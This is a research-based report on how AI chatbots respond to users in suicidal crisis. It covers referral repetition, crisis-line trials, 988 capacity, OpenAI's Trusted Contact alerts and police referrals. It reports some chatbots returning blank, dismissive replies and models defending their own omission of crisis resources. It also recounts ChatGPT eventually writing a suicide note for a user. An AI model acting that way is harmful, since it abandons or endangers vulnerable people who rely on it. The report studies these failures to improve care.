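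The script is also the audit's main limitation. Real people soften, explain themselves or change their minds, but the scripted user sent the same ten lines whatever the chatbot wrote. So a chatbot that asked a good question about barriers got another stock refusal. All the conversations were in English, and only one human rater checked the coding of the replies' content, for 100 replies.

Nepal and colleagues also used the models without system prompts, so their results don't exactly describe the consumer apps. On Claude.ai, a user who had turned down Claude's suggestion might still see a helpline banner, and Fable 5.1, which was not in the audit, has published instructions to keep a path to help open. Both could raise the number of offers a user sees, but the two-hour gap between banners would probably keep the total well below ten.

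### When a referral is incomplete

Another test from October 2026 seems at first to contradict the 99.7% figure. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models for Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, most of them three turns long, on subjects that included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis and eating disorders. Each conversation had its own list of about ten things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. A panel of three language models judged which of these a reply had done, and each tested model's score was the share of the total weight its replies earned.

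The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. The median was 94.5% for avoiding harmful content, 70.3% for providing the right resources and 46.0% for calming the situation.

The best-known result combines two of these measures. Rein and colleagues took the conversations in which a model had met every criterion for recognising the crisis, then counted those in which it missed at least one resource criterion:

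recognition–action gap = recognised conversations missing at least one resource action ÷ all recognised conversations = 12,824 ÷ 36,337 = 35.3%

The rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. This does not necessarily mean that chatbots notice a crisis and then fail to refer people to help a third of the time. According to the summary of the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources."

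A reply can fail a resource criterion and still direct the user to human help. The criterion might call for a particular crisis service or safety step, so a reply that recommends a therapist fails if the clinician wanted an emergency service. Rein and colleagues examined 200 randomly chosen conversations from the gap. The chatbot offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77.0%. It offered at least one adequate route in 92.0%, only a route that was inadequate to the risk in 2.5%, and no route in 5.5%.

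If 5.5% of the 35.3% offered no route to human help, that is about 1.9% of recognised conversations. About 98% therefore offered some form of human help, assuming that replies which met every resource criterion also did. This is nearer to the figure people usually have in mind than either rate alone. It is also close to the result from Nepal and colleagues, even though the conversations in DistressBench include more indirect signs of distress.

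The rest of the apparent conflict comes from what each study counted. Nepal and colleagues accepted any referral, however brief, whereas DistressBench required every resource action that a clinician had specified, using American services as the standard. DistressBench also scored only the last reply. In 21% of the multi-turn conversations in the sample, the chatbot had pointed the user to help earlier but did not do so in its final message. Nepal and colleagues would have recorded both the referral and its later omission.

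It is harder to say how much an incomplete referral matters. The clinicians agreed fairly well on whether a reply met a given criterion but hardly at all on whether they would send it to a real person. Replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, modestly more than the 58.2% met by replies they wouldn't send.

Some of the omissions also seem to reflect a different idea of what makes a good reply. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own replies beside replies that met a criterion the models had missed, and asked which was better. The models usually chose their own. In 39.4% of the explanations concerning resources, they explicitly defended the omission. If a developer has trained a model to treat shorter, less directive answers as kinder, telling it about more helplines won't change much.

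### Repeat the referral, drop it or ask why

California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services since January 2026. But Nepal and colleagues found no law or testing framework that specifies what a chatbot should do if the user declines the referral.

There is a good case for offering a crisis line again after someone refuses it. Most people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide don't call it, and people are usually least willing to look for help when their symptoms are worst, which psychologists call help negation. A chatbot that treats one refusal as final will therefore tend to stop offering the line to the people in most danger.

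Gatekeeper training prepares people without clinical training, such as school staff, to help someone who may be suicidal. The programme Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) is named after the three steps it teaches: asking openly whether the person is thinking of suicide, persuading them to accept help, and putting them in touch with someone who can give it. Persuading them mostly involves finding out what is keeping them from accepting help and helping to solve it.

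Today's chatbots do the first and last of those steps. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, 72.6% of first replies asked about the user's safety and nearly all gave a referral, but almost none of the later replies did the persuading that comes in between. A gatekeeper can also do more than give a phone number when making a referral. For example, a teacher can walk a pupil to a counsellor.

Others complain that referrals feel like dismissal. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Crisis Now that a chatbot faced with a suicidal user usually responds with, in effect, "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else." Someone who has finally told the truth about how they feel may take repeated mentions of 988 as a refusal to listen. Elliot Taylor, ThroughLine's founder, told Reuters that when a chatbot ends the conversation, nobody knows what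 happened next, and the person may still have no support.

Some systems cut people off. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* has its chatbot, Pi, interrupt conversations that could encourage suicide, but Pi also acknowledges the user's distress and links to local services. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a safety filter. The blanks were most common when users were escalating or agitated and rare when they disclosed suicidal plans. The overall rate fell to 1.7% with Fable 5.1, but a blank reply is very dismissive and gives the user no helpline.

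Companies seem to want to avoid badgering people. Anthropic tests whether Claude "provides resources without being overbearing" in longer conversations, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a supportive space that can guide people towards friends, family or a professional "when appropriate". This makes sense, because a person who is still talking can still change their mind, and pressing the point could drive them away. The danger is that the chatbot becomes the person's only confidant, which is the opposite of what gatekeeper training aims for.

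A chatbot can repeat a referral and still keep listening, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash fits Torous's description, since it repeated the referral almost every time but offered to keep talking in only 0.7% of its replies and asked about safety in 2.0%. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated the referral nearly as often, but it also offered to keep talking and asked about safety in about 95% of its replies. The dismissal complaint is a strong argument against Gemini's approach and a much weaker one against Luna's.

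When someone refuses a crisis line, the best response usually seems to be to stay in the conversation and ask what puts them off, for example with "What worries you about calling?" The question shows interest in the person, and the answer gives the chatbot something new to say. Anthropic and OpenAI have already written much of that material. Both say on their help pages that people don't need to be in immediate danger to call, that many helplines take texts or chats, and that the person answering will guide the conversation. Users currently have to find those pages themselves, but a chatbot that asked about their worries could give them the relevant information.

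If a user fears that a helpline will contact the police or their family, the chatbot can't honestly rule that out. It can explain that staff usually keep calls confidential, that the main exception is an immediate and serious risk to someone's safety, and that the user can ask about the policy before saying anything else. If the user still declines, the chatbot can suggest making a safety plan or talking to a trusted friend.

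The evidence for this approach is weaker than the argument for it. Nepal and colleagues note that programmes to promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes towards it but not, on average, their behaviour, and that nobody has tested which kind of continued engagement works best after a chatbot's referral fails. Koko's randomised trial tested barrier reduction, but its participants had just posted in an app rather than spent an hour confiding in a chatbot.

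A chatbot should also press harder when the danger is greater. If a user has a passive wish to be dead, it can reasonably let the subject rest for several turns and then come back to it. If a user intends to act today, it should keep urging them to contact emergency services or get another person into the room, even if that might annoy them.

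## Whether people use the crisis line, and whether it helps

Two randomised trials have tested whether barrier reduction gets more people to contact a crisis line, and only one found a benefit. The difference between them may help show what a chatbot should do after a user refuses a referral.

### Two trials of barrier reduction

Koko assigned new users at random to one of two versions of its app when they signed up. Of the 1,580 people its system later identified as being in crisis, 775 were in the treatment group and 805 in the control group. In the trial that Jaroszewski and colleagues describe, they went through these steps:

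1. Everyone saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and their problem.
2. The control group then went back to using the app. Koko asked the treatment group how likely they were to try the services.
3. People who answered "very likely" also went back to the app. The rest saw a menu of five common worries and could tap any of them to read an answer two or three sentences long. Someone afraid of a police visit, for example, read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.
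4. Five hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services.

Only 21.8% of the treatment group said they were very likely to use the services. Among the others, the most common reason was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), followed by not wanting the police called (42.5%) and feeling that their thoughts were too intense (30.7%). Some didn't trust professionals (19.7%) or had no phone (13.7%).

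At the follow-up, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said they had used a service, a relative increase of 23%, or about one extra user for every 11 people treated. But only 652 people, 41.3% of the total, answered. If everyone who didn't answer also didn't use a service, the rates fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra user for every 23 people treated. People at high risk were slightly less likely to answer, so the evidence is weakest for the people who matter most.

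Even the lower figures are self-reported. People whom an app has just encouraged to use a crisis line may feel more pressure to say they tried it, which would inflate the treatment group's rate. For over 40% of those who reported using a service, the researchers also don't know which one they tried. Those who named one mostly texted. In the treatment group, 18.5% said they had used a crisis text line and 5.2% a suicide hotline.

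People's predictions about whether they would use a service were a poor guide to whether they later reported using one. In the treatment group, 69.0% of those who had said "very likely" reported using a service, compared with 43.3% of those who hadn't. This supports offering a referral again after someone refuses.

The second trial took place on the website of 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national crisis line. About 3,800 people a month take the site's anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. Some 70% of them score in the severe range, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the line. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports the trial, in which the organisation tried a version of Koko's method on 1,222 people with severe scores. The trial left out anyone who already said they were very likely to make contact.

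Both groups had to say why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The control group then read the site's usual general advice. The treatment group read a message about the reason they had given, with a quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counsellors. At the end, everyone chose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the treatment group and 35.7% of the control group chose the helpline. The tailored messages did raise how likely people said they were to contact the line later. On a five-point scale, both groups started at about 2.4, and the treatment group ended at 2.78 and the control group at 2.55. Because the line is anonymous, nobody knows whether they later contacted it.

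| | Koko | Dutch crisis line |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | App users whose posts signalled a crisis | People with severe suicidal thoughts who weren't already very likely to make contact |
| What the control group received | A list of services | A question about barriers, then general advice |
| Measure of use | The person's own report, hours later | A click on the helpline button |
| Treatment group | 48.9% | 33.1% |
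| Control group | 39.8% | 35.7% |
| Difference in percentage points, with 95% interval | +9 (+2 to +17) | −3 (−9 to +4) |

The two results are compatible, since a true benefit of two to four points would fit both intervals. If the methods did differ in effect, the control groups may explain why. Koko asked its control group nothing, while the Dutch site asked everyone about their barriers. Perhaps asking about barriers is enough to increase use, and the tailored answer adds little. Jaroszewski and colleagues raise the possibility that merely asking people how likely they were to use a service made them more likely to use it. They also found that neither the particular worries people explored nor the number of worries predicted who later used a service.

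The Dutch figures are weak evidence for the same conclusion. At least 22% of everyone randomised, including those who dropped out, chose the helpline, whereas fewer than 10% of high scorers normally reach the contact page. But the participants were volunteers, and the study ended by making them choose between two buttons, which could account for much of the difference.

The two results may also differ for more ordinary reasons. Koko relied on people's own reports, which its treatment group may have exaggerated, while the Dutch site counted clicks. The Dutch site also tried to address worries that are harder to resolve. The most common, chosen by 27% of participants, was that their problems weren't serious enough. Koko's designers had met a similar belief, that the person wasn't in danger and could cope alone, and deliberately left it off the menu. A fact about police visits can correct a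 misconception, but software can't tell whether someone is wrong about being in danger, and contradicting them might feel dismissive.

A trial with three groups could settle whether the question and the tailored answer each help. The first group would get only a referral, the second would also be asked what puts them off using it, and the third would get the referral, the question and a tailored answer. AI companies could run this trial quickly because they have far more users than Koko had. Developers have little reason to wait for the results before adding the question, but they should be less confident that the tailored answer helps, because the only trial to isolate it found no effect on what people did.

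### Crisis lines in search results and on social media

Search engines began adding crisis-line notices to searches about suicide in 2010, so they offer a longer record than chatbots do. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, used searches from 2016 and 2017 to test whether the notices changed what people searched for next. At the time, Google and Bing both showed the notices in the United States and the United Kingdom, but only Google showed them in Hong Kong and Taiwan. If the notices had an effect, Google users in Hong Kong and Taiwan should have searched differently from Bing users there.

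The data didn't show that the notices reduced repeat searches about suicide. In Taiwan, 75.5% of Google users and 80.1% of Bing users searched about suicide again. In Hong Kong, the rate was higher among Google users, at 75.0% compared with 69.6% for Bing users. Neither difference was statistically significant. People who clicked on a notice were about as likely to search about suicide again as those who didn't (38.6% and 40.1%).

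Cheng and Yom-Tov conclude that the notices do no harm and that any benefit to search behaviour is small. Their data can't show whether anyone called. The notice prints the phone number, so the person it helps most may call without clicking, and would look the same in the data as someone who ignored it.

*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) counted calls from a search advertisement for the American national hotline that ran for 16 days in 2019. Google displayed the ad 16,505 times, and people clicked on it 664 times and made 101 calls from the page it linked to. That is 15% of clicks and 0.6% of displays, and each call cost $13.57. There was no comparison group, so some of the callers might have found the number anyway. The paper also cites reports that search engines' own notices have in some cases raised calls to the hotline by 10%.

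The advertisements in a second campaign in Australia linked to a website with personal stories and calming activities as well as hotlines. People whose searches expressed suicidal intent clicked on the advertisement 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for those searching for help and 5.1% for those searching about troubles such as debt or loneliness. This fits the idea of help negation, but among people who clicked, those who had made explicitly suicidal searches were more likely to use the site than those who had searched about such troubles.

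Much of the large gap between 0.6% for a search advertisement and at least 16% in both of Koko's groups comes from what each study counted. An advertisement may appear several times to one person, or to a student writing an essay. Koko's users had just written messages that classifiers flagged as describing a crisis of their own, and their results were self-reported. A chatbot's referral probably falls somewhere in between, because the user has often said a good deal about their situation, as on Koko, but may have come to the chatbot for something else.

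Like search engines, social media platforms show crisis hotlines when someone posts or searches for words such as "suicide". Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, point out that little research has examined whether young people use the hotlines they are shown this way. They ran a randomised test of an alternative, a single-session intervention. This is a short self-guided exercise that a person can finish in one sitting, so it can offer something to people who would not call a hotline. Later researchers cite this work as evidence that few people use a hotline that appears without any context.

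### Why people who confide in a chatbot don't call

People were reluctant to call crisis lines long before chatbots existed. *Use, Potential Use, and Awareness of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2023) reports a June 2023 survey of 4,942 American adults, in which 41.8% had heard of 988 and 0.8% had used it for themselves. Only 24.6% said they would be very likely to use it if they or someone they loved were in crisis. According to *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026), fewer than one in five people in crisis use it. A chatbot that mentions 988 makes users aware of the number but does nothing about any reluctance to call.

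*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the closest look at chatbot users themselves, draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 clinicians, advocates and researchers. Most of the 53 had used ChatGPT. None reported contacting a crisis line afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept referring them to one. One person wrote that they got frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and that they then went to sleep.

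Referrals from chatbots may still sometimes work, despite the striking result of zero out of 53. Ajmani and colleagues recruited people who had chosen a chatbot and were mostly happy with it. Someone who used a chatbot for a minute and then called 988 might not have thought of that as an experience with AI to report. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts. Many of the others were going through a break-up, a family fight or worsening depression, and may not have received a referral or thought a crisis line was meant for them.

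Their reasons for choosing a chatbot help explain the result. About a third had no professional or friend available at the time, a third feared people would judge them, and a quarter didn't want to burden anyone. The researchers asked why people had turned to AI, not why they refused a crisis line. Still, someone who chose a chatbot to avoid a person's judgment is unlikely to welcome a referral to a stranger. More than half had never tried a crisis line.

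MDedge reports on a survey of 118 young adults in Oregon with suicidal thoughts. Those who had never texted a crisis line cited embarrassment and doubts about whether it works. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who researches mental health policy at Syracuse University, says in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* that many people also worry about forced hospitalisation. When she surveyed adults under 50 about where they might look for support, far more named generative AI than 988.

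Counting only calls to crisis lines would miss most of the help that Ajmani's respondents found after talking to the chatbot. Of the respondents, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative, and 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested. Almost four in ten reached another person, none of them through a crisis line, the service that chatbots recommend most. Nobody knows how many would have done these things anyway.

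The experts in the study therefore suggested that the chatbot help the user name one person to contact and work out what to say, so that the user is better prepared to act. Ajmani and colleagues call these "bridge conversations" and accept that they may be unsuitable when someone needs help immediately. The idea is plausible, particularly for people who want company more than crisis care, but nobody has yet shown that it increases the number who make contact. It also keeps the user talking to the chatbot for longer than giving a phone number would.

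### Whether contact helps

Ajmani and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of suicidal callers by Gould and colleagues as evidence that 988, the American crisis line, reduces immediate risk. The federal agency that funds 988 also says that most people who contact the line feel less suicidal and more hopeful afterwards.

Comparing how callers feel before and after a call can overstate its effect, because people tend to call at their worst moment and some would have felt better an hour later without calling. A trial that turned callers away at random would remove this doubt, but no ethics board would allow it. The evidence that a call brings short-term relief is therefore decent but not conclusive. Finding out whether crisis lines prevent deaths needs a different kind of study.

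In July 2022 the United States replaced the crisis line's ten-digit number with 988, and it put more than $1.5 billion into expanding the line. Vishal Patel and two colleagues published a study of the change in *JAMA* in April 2026. They fitted a statistical model to death records from 1999 until the change, then projected how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide had the earlier pattern continued. According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), the model projected 39,901 deaths between July 2022 and December 2024, and 35,529 were recorded, which is 4,372 (11.0%) fewer.

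A projection of this kind can show that deaths fell below their earlier path by more than chance would explain, but not why. The model's margin of error, from 38,924 to 40,878 deaths, covers random variation around the old pattern, but not the possibility that the pattern was about to change for reasons unrelated to 988. If an improving economy or better treatment had reduced suicides in those same months, the drop measured after 988 began would include that reduction too.

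Patel and his colleagues knew this and made several comparisons to narrow down the cause:

| Comparison | Change in suicide deaths against the projection |
|---|---|
| All Americans aged 15 to 34 | −11.0% |
| The same ages in the 10 states where answered calls grew most (by 146%) | −18.2% |
| The same ages in the 10 states where answered calls grew least (by 24%) | −10.6% |
| Americans aged 65 and over, who use the line less | −4.5% |
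| Young people in England, which had no such change | No similar fall |

Deaths from cancer, which a crisis line shouldn't affect, didn't change significantly, and leaving the pandemic years out of the model made little difference. These checks make it less likely that the result is an artifact of the method or reflects a trend shared by other countries.

The comparison between states is weaker than it looks. Deaths fell by 10.6% even in the 10 states where calls grew least, close to the national fall of 11.0%. If calls accounted for the whole difference between the two groups of states, and the relation were linear, deaths would still have fallen by about 9% in a state with no growth in calls. More calls would then explain only a small part of the national decline. The middle 30 states also don't fit the pattern. If the separate projections roughly add up, deaths there must have fallen slightly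 less on average than in the 10 states with the least growth.

Ueda-Ballmer raises another objection to the state comparison, which is that the states that took up 988 most eagerly may also have been investing more in suicide prevention generally, so their larger decline could have come from other programmes. The older age group gives another rough check. If the 4.5% fall among people over 65 reflects a trend across all ages, about 6.5 percentage points of the fall among young people, or some 2,600 deaths, are left to explain. That is still a lot of lives, but the estimate is unreliable because young and old people's suicide rates often change for different reasons.

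The 988 crisis line probably prevented some deaths. Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, quotes Jill Harkavy-Friedman of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, who found the results very positive and wants other researchers to replicate them. The figure of nearly 4,400 is best read as the size of an unexplained decline. The crisis line may account for a modest share of that decline or most of it.

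Findings about people who called 988 may not apply to people referred by a chatbot, because the callers were largely those willing to call. Someone who contacts 988 only because a chatbot persuaded them to may benefit less because they are more doubtful, or more because they would otherwise have had no help. No study has followed people from a chatbot's referral through a call to see how they were doing a week later.

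### How many more contacts 988 would receive

If developers found a way to get more people to use crisis lines, the lines would need enough capacity to answer them. OpenAI's figure is that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Assuming 15% of them are in the United States, that is roughly 180,000 people a week.

*988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* records 542,055 calls, texts and chats in March 2024, including about 60,000 calls for the separate Veterans Crisis Line. By March 2026 the volume had risen by nearly 50%, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). That suggests 720,000 to 810,000 contacts a month, or roughly 170,000 a week. On these assumptions, the number of Americans who show explicit signs of suicidal intent on ChatGPT each week is about the same as the number of contacts 988 receives for any reason.

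| Share of the 180,000 who contact 988 | Extra contacts a week | Increase in 988's volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,800 | 1% |
| 10% | 18,000 | 11% |
| 30% | 54,000 | 32% |

The American share is a guess, and doubling it would double every figure in the table. The table also overstates the increase in one respect, because some of these people already contact 988 and are counted in its current volume. Including other chatbots would make the increase larger.

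At 1%, which is near the rate for the search advertisement, call centre staff would not notice the extra load. At 10%, the extra load would be smaller than the growth in 988's volume in the year to March 2026, which KFF puts at 15%, so the lines could probably absorb it with some warning. At 30%, they would need about a third more capacity.

False alarms could matter as much as uptake. Under the same assumptions, a detector with the accuracy of Koko's classifiers would wrongly flag about 2.4 million Americans a week. If 1% of them contacted 988, it would receive 24,000 more contacts a week, more than if 10% of the people in real danger contacted it. Most of these contacts would be short, and some callers might well be glad of the conversation. But a developer that shows 988 to millions of people needs to consider how the extra contacts could affect others waiting for help.

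The extra demand would probably fall on texts and chats, the least steady part of the service, because people who have been typing to a chatbot may well prefer to type to a counsellor, as Koko's users did. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that text volume grew by about 260% between July 2022 and September 2025, while call volume grew by 87%. The share of calls answered rose over that period, while the shares of texts and chats answered fluctuated. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) adds that response times for texts and chats varied widely in fiscal 2025. Long waits are a particular problem for people who have just left a chatbot that answers in seconds and who can go straight back to it.

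Shastri reports a federal budget request of $534.6 million for the crisis line in fiscal 2027, when the government expects 11 million contacts. That is about $49 per contact. At that rate, answering 18,000 more contacts a week would cost around $45 million a year, not counting what the states pay. Patel and his colleagues note that funding is already too low to meet demand in nearly half of the states.

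## Alerting a relative, a friend or the police

Many people who confide in a chatbot won't call a crisis line, however often the chatbot suggests it. The company that runs the chatbot can alert someone else, such as a friend, a parent or, when other people are in danger, the police. Each of these alerts requires the company's staff to read private conversations.

### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026 OpenAI began offering Trusted Contact, which lets adults who use ChatGPT name someone for the company to alert if they seem to be at serious risk of suicide. OpenAI describes the process in this order:

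1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.
3. OpenAI's automated systems look for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. When the systems flag a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to start.
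5. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation, usually aiming to finish in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message or in the app.

The notice contains nothing from the conversation beyond its topic. The sample in OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* names the user and says they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. It asks the contact to reach out, but adds that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe. A contact who is worried about the user's immediate safety should call the emergency services or a crisis helpline.

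The one-hour target covers only the review. The contact may be asleep or on a plane when the notice arrives, and OpenAI warns users not to rely on the feature alone. The feature also works only in personal accounts, not in those provided by an employer or university.

Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI's help page doesn't cover what happens if they do so after the warning but before the review ends. If removing the contact stops the alert, the user can veto it until then. If it doesn't, OpenAI may alert someone the user has just tried to exclude. OpenAI should state publicly which applies, because users need to know what they are agreeing to.

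### Alerts to parents

OpenAI built Trusted Contact on an earlier feature for teenagers. The company introduced parental controls in September 2025, after a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT for months took his own life, according to TechYes' *Chatgpt trusted contact emergency self harm notification*. A parent links their account to the teenager's. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that parents can't read the conversations, but they may receive an alert if the software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The alert includes only what the parent needs to know to help keep the teenager safe.

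The threshold for alerting a teenager's parents, "possible signs of acute distress", seems lower than the one for adults, which requires a serious concern about suicide. That is reasonable, since parents are responsible for their children and usually live with them. But more of the alerts will be false alarms, and each one may reveal something the teenager wanted to keep private.

TechYes reports that Meta has a similar alert for parents that depends on repeated behaviour. Waiting for repetition should reduce false alarms, because a single worrying message may come from curiosity or homework, but the alert will miss a teenager who mentions suicide only once.

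### Getting people to name a contact

OpenAI can't turn Trusted Contact on for every adult by default, because it first needs to know which friend to alert. It could ask all new users to name someone, or ask them when they first mention feeling low. At present, users have to find the feature themselves. On a computer, they click their profile name, open the settings and look for the Trusted Contacts menu, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety*.

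Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported in September that setting up the feature might be challenging for someone in crisis. A friend can also take up to a week to accept an invitation, which is too long to wait in a crisis.

There are no public figures on how many people have signed up or how many alerts OpenAI has sent. The company gave NPR none, and a spokesperson said only that it had seen "good adoption" (NPR, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026).

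Enrolment probably limits the feature more than detection does. Suppose that 5% of users in danger have named a contact, 80% of those contacts have accepted, the software flags 80% of cases and reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged cases. Out of 1,000 people in danger, 29 would have a contact who receives an alert. Perfect detection and review would raise that to 40, whereas increasing enrolment to 20% instead would raise it to 115. These rates are invented, but enrolment is unlikely to be high, because the setting is optional and a reporter struggled to find it.

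If chatbots asked everyone to name a contact, human reviewers would have many more conversations to read. About 1.2 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. If all of them had a contact and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would occupy 5,000 full-time staff, before counting false alarms. If only 5% had one, 250 would be enough. A company that promotes the feature therefore also has to hire reviewers, or reviews will miss the one-hour target.

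Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the feature is a small step in the right direction. She said that a user could switch to an account without a contact, and that an invitation the friend doesn't accept could cause more stress. An invitation sent when the user isn't in crisis would be less risky, because a refusal would hurt less and the user could calmly ask someone else. This is a good reason to ask every user once, at sign-up, with an easy way to skip the question.

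### What to tell the user and the contact

Warning users before an alert gives them time to avoid it. They might stop talking, remove the contact or open another account. But a warning also lets them call the friend themselves, which may well be better than having the friend hear from a company. An optional feature also depends on trust. People who learned that OpenAI had secretly contacted their sister would probably remove her as a contact and tell others to do the same. For suicide risk, the benefits of a warning seem to outweigh the risk that users will avoid the alert.

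The case for warning users before alerting someone is much weaker when they may be planning to attack other people, since a warning could prompt them to destroy evidence or act sooner. OpenAI's account of how it refers users to the police doesn't mention warning them.

Deciding how much the notice should reveal is harder. Leaving out the conversation protects the user's privacy and probably makes people more willing to sign up. But the contact then can't tell whether the user mentioned a passing wish to be dead or a suicide plan for that night, or judge whether to send a text or drive over. When users set up the feature, OpenAI could let them choose whether alerts include how urgent the situation seems. Someone might be willing to let a brother know that much without wanting him to read the conversation.

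The reviewers help filter out false alarms, but they have only the text to judge from. OpenAI also describes them as specially trained but does not call them licensed clinicians.

### What an alert could have changed for Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a former public health policy analyst, was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. She had moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, a few months earlier. They knew she was depressed and had helped her find a therapist. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. But her parents, her therapist and her best friend did not know that she was suicidal.

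She had told ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry, using a popular prompt from Reddit. Months after her death, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found the nearly 1,800-page log. According to an NPR report that draws on the log, ChatGPT suggested professional help, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line. Nobody knows whether she contacted 988. Her mother, Laura Reiley, thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, "probably because it was a lot of bullet points".

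Trusted Contact came 15 months too late for Rottenberg, but we can roughly work out where it would have failed. Detection probably wouldn't have been the main obstacle, because she told ChatGPT directly that she was having suicidal thoughts and later asked it to write a suicide note, which it eventually did. The short notice would also have been enough. Her parents lived with her and were already trying to help, but they didn't know she had talked about suicide.

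The weak point is that users have to enrol by naming a contact. Reiley describes her daughter as deeply ashamed of falling apart, and someone hiding suicidal thoughts from family and friends has little reason to give one of their email addresses to the software she is confiding in. Her daughter mostly used ChatGPT for things like recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy, and if it had asked her earlier, naming her best friend as a contact might have seemed like a formality.

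Other designs would have helped her less. OpenAI's parental alerts cover only teenagers, so they wouldn't have reached her parents, even though she was living with them. The company wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police either. A warning before an alert might have led her to remove the contact, or pushed her to have the conversation she had been avoiding.

Wilcox wants a trained person to be able to join a conversation like Rottenberg's and ask what is going on. Rottenberg wouldn't have needed to name anyone in advance, and she could have talked to a stranger without her family finding out, though she could still have refused. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. The chatbot could have done that without involving anyone else, and it might have led Rottenberg to talk to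 someone.

Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have shown in her relationships with real people. That may be true, but Rottenberg might also have told nobody. Mental health experts who spoke to NPR (2026) think that general-purpose chatbots have become much safer since Rottenberg's death. But safer replies would not have alerted her parents.

### When other people are in danger

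In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that its reviewers might refer a user to the police over an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for people's privacy. Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that many users were furious to learn that the company scanned their conversations and might report them.

Six months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher's aide at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her account the previous June over scenarios of gun violence. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees had considered alerting the police. Owen and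 Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, write that the company's leaders decided the conversations didn't meet the threshold for alerting the police. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company until after the attack.

OpenAI was slow to tell the government even after the shooting. The next day, its staff met a representative of the province to discuss a possible Canadian office, in a meeting scheduled weeks earlier. The company asked for a police contact the day after that, but the province says OpenAI never told any member of the government that it might have evidence. Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026) gives this chronology.

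Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not referred the account to the police because in June 2025 it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She said OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria.

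Much of the trouble came from requiring that harm be "imminent". The attack came about eight months after the June ban, so it wasn't imminent in any ordinary sense when the account was banned. This test suits a bomb threat but works badly for someone who returns to violent scenarios over a long period. OpenAI's April 2026 policy still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If the Tumbler Ridge account would now qualify, reviewers must be interpreting "imminent" loosely, and outsiders can't tell how loosely.

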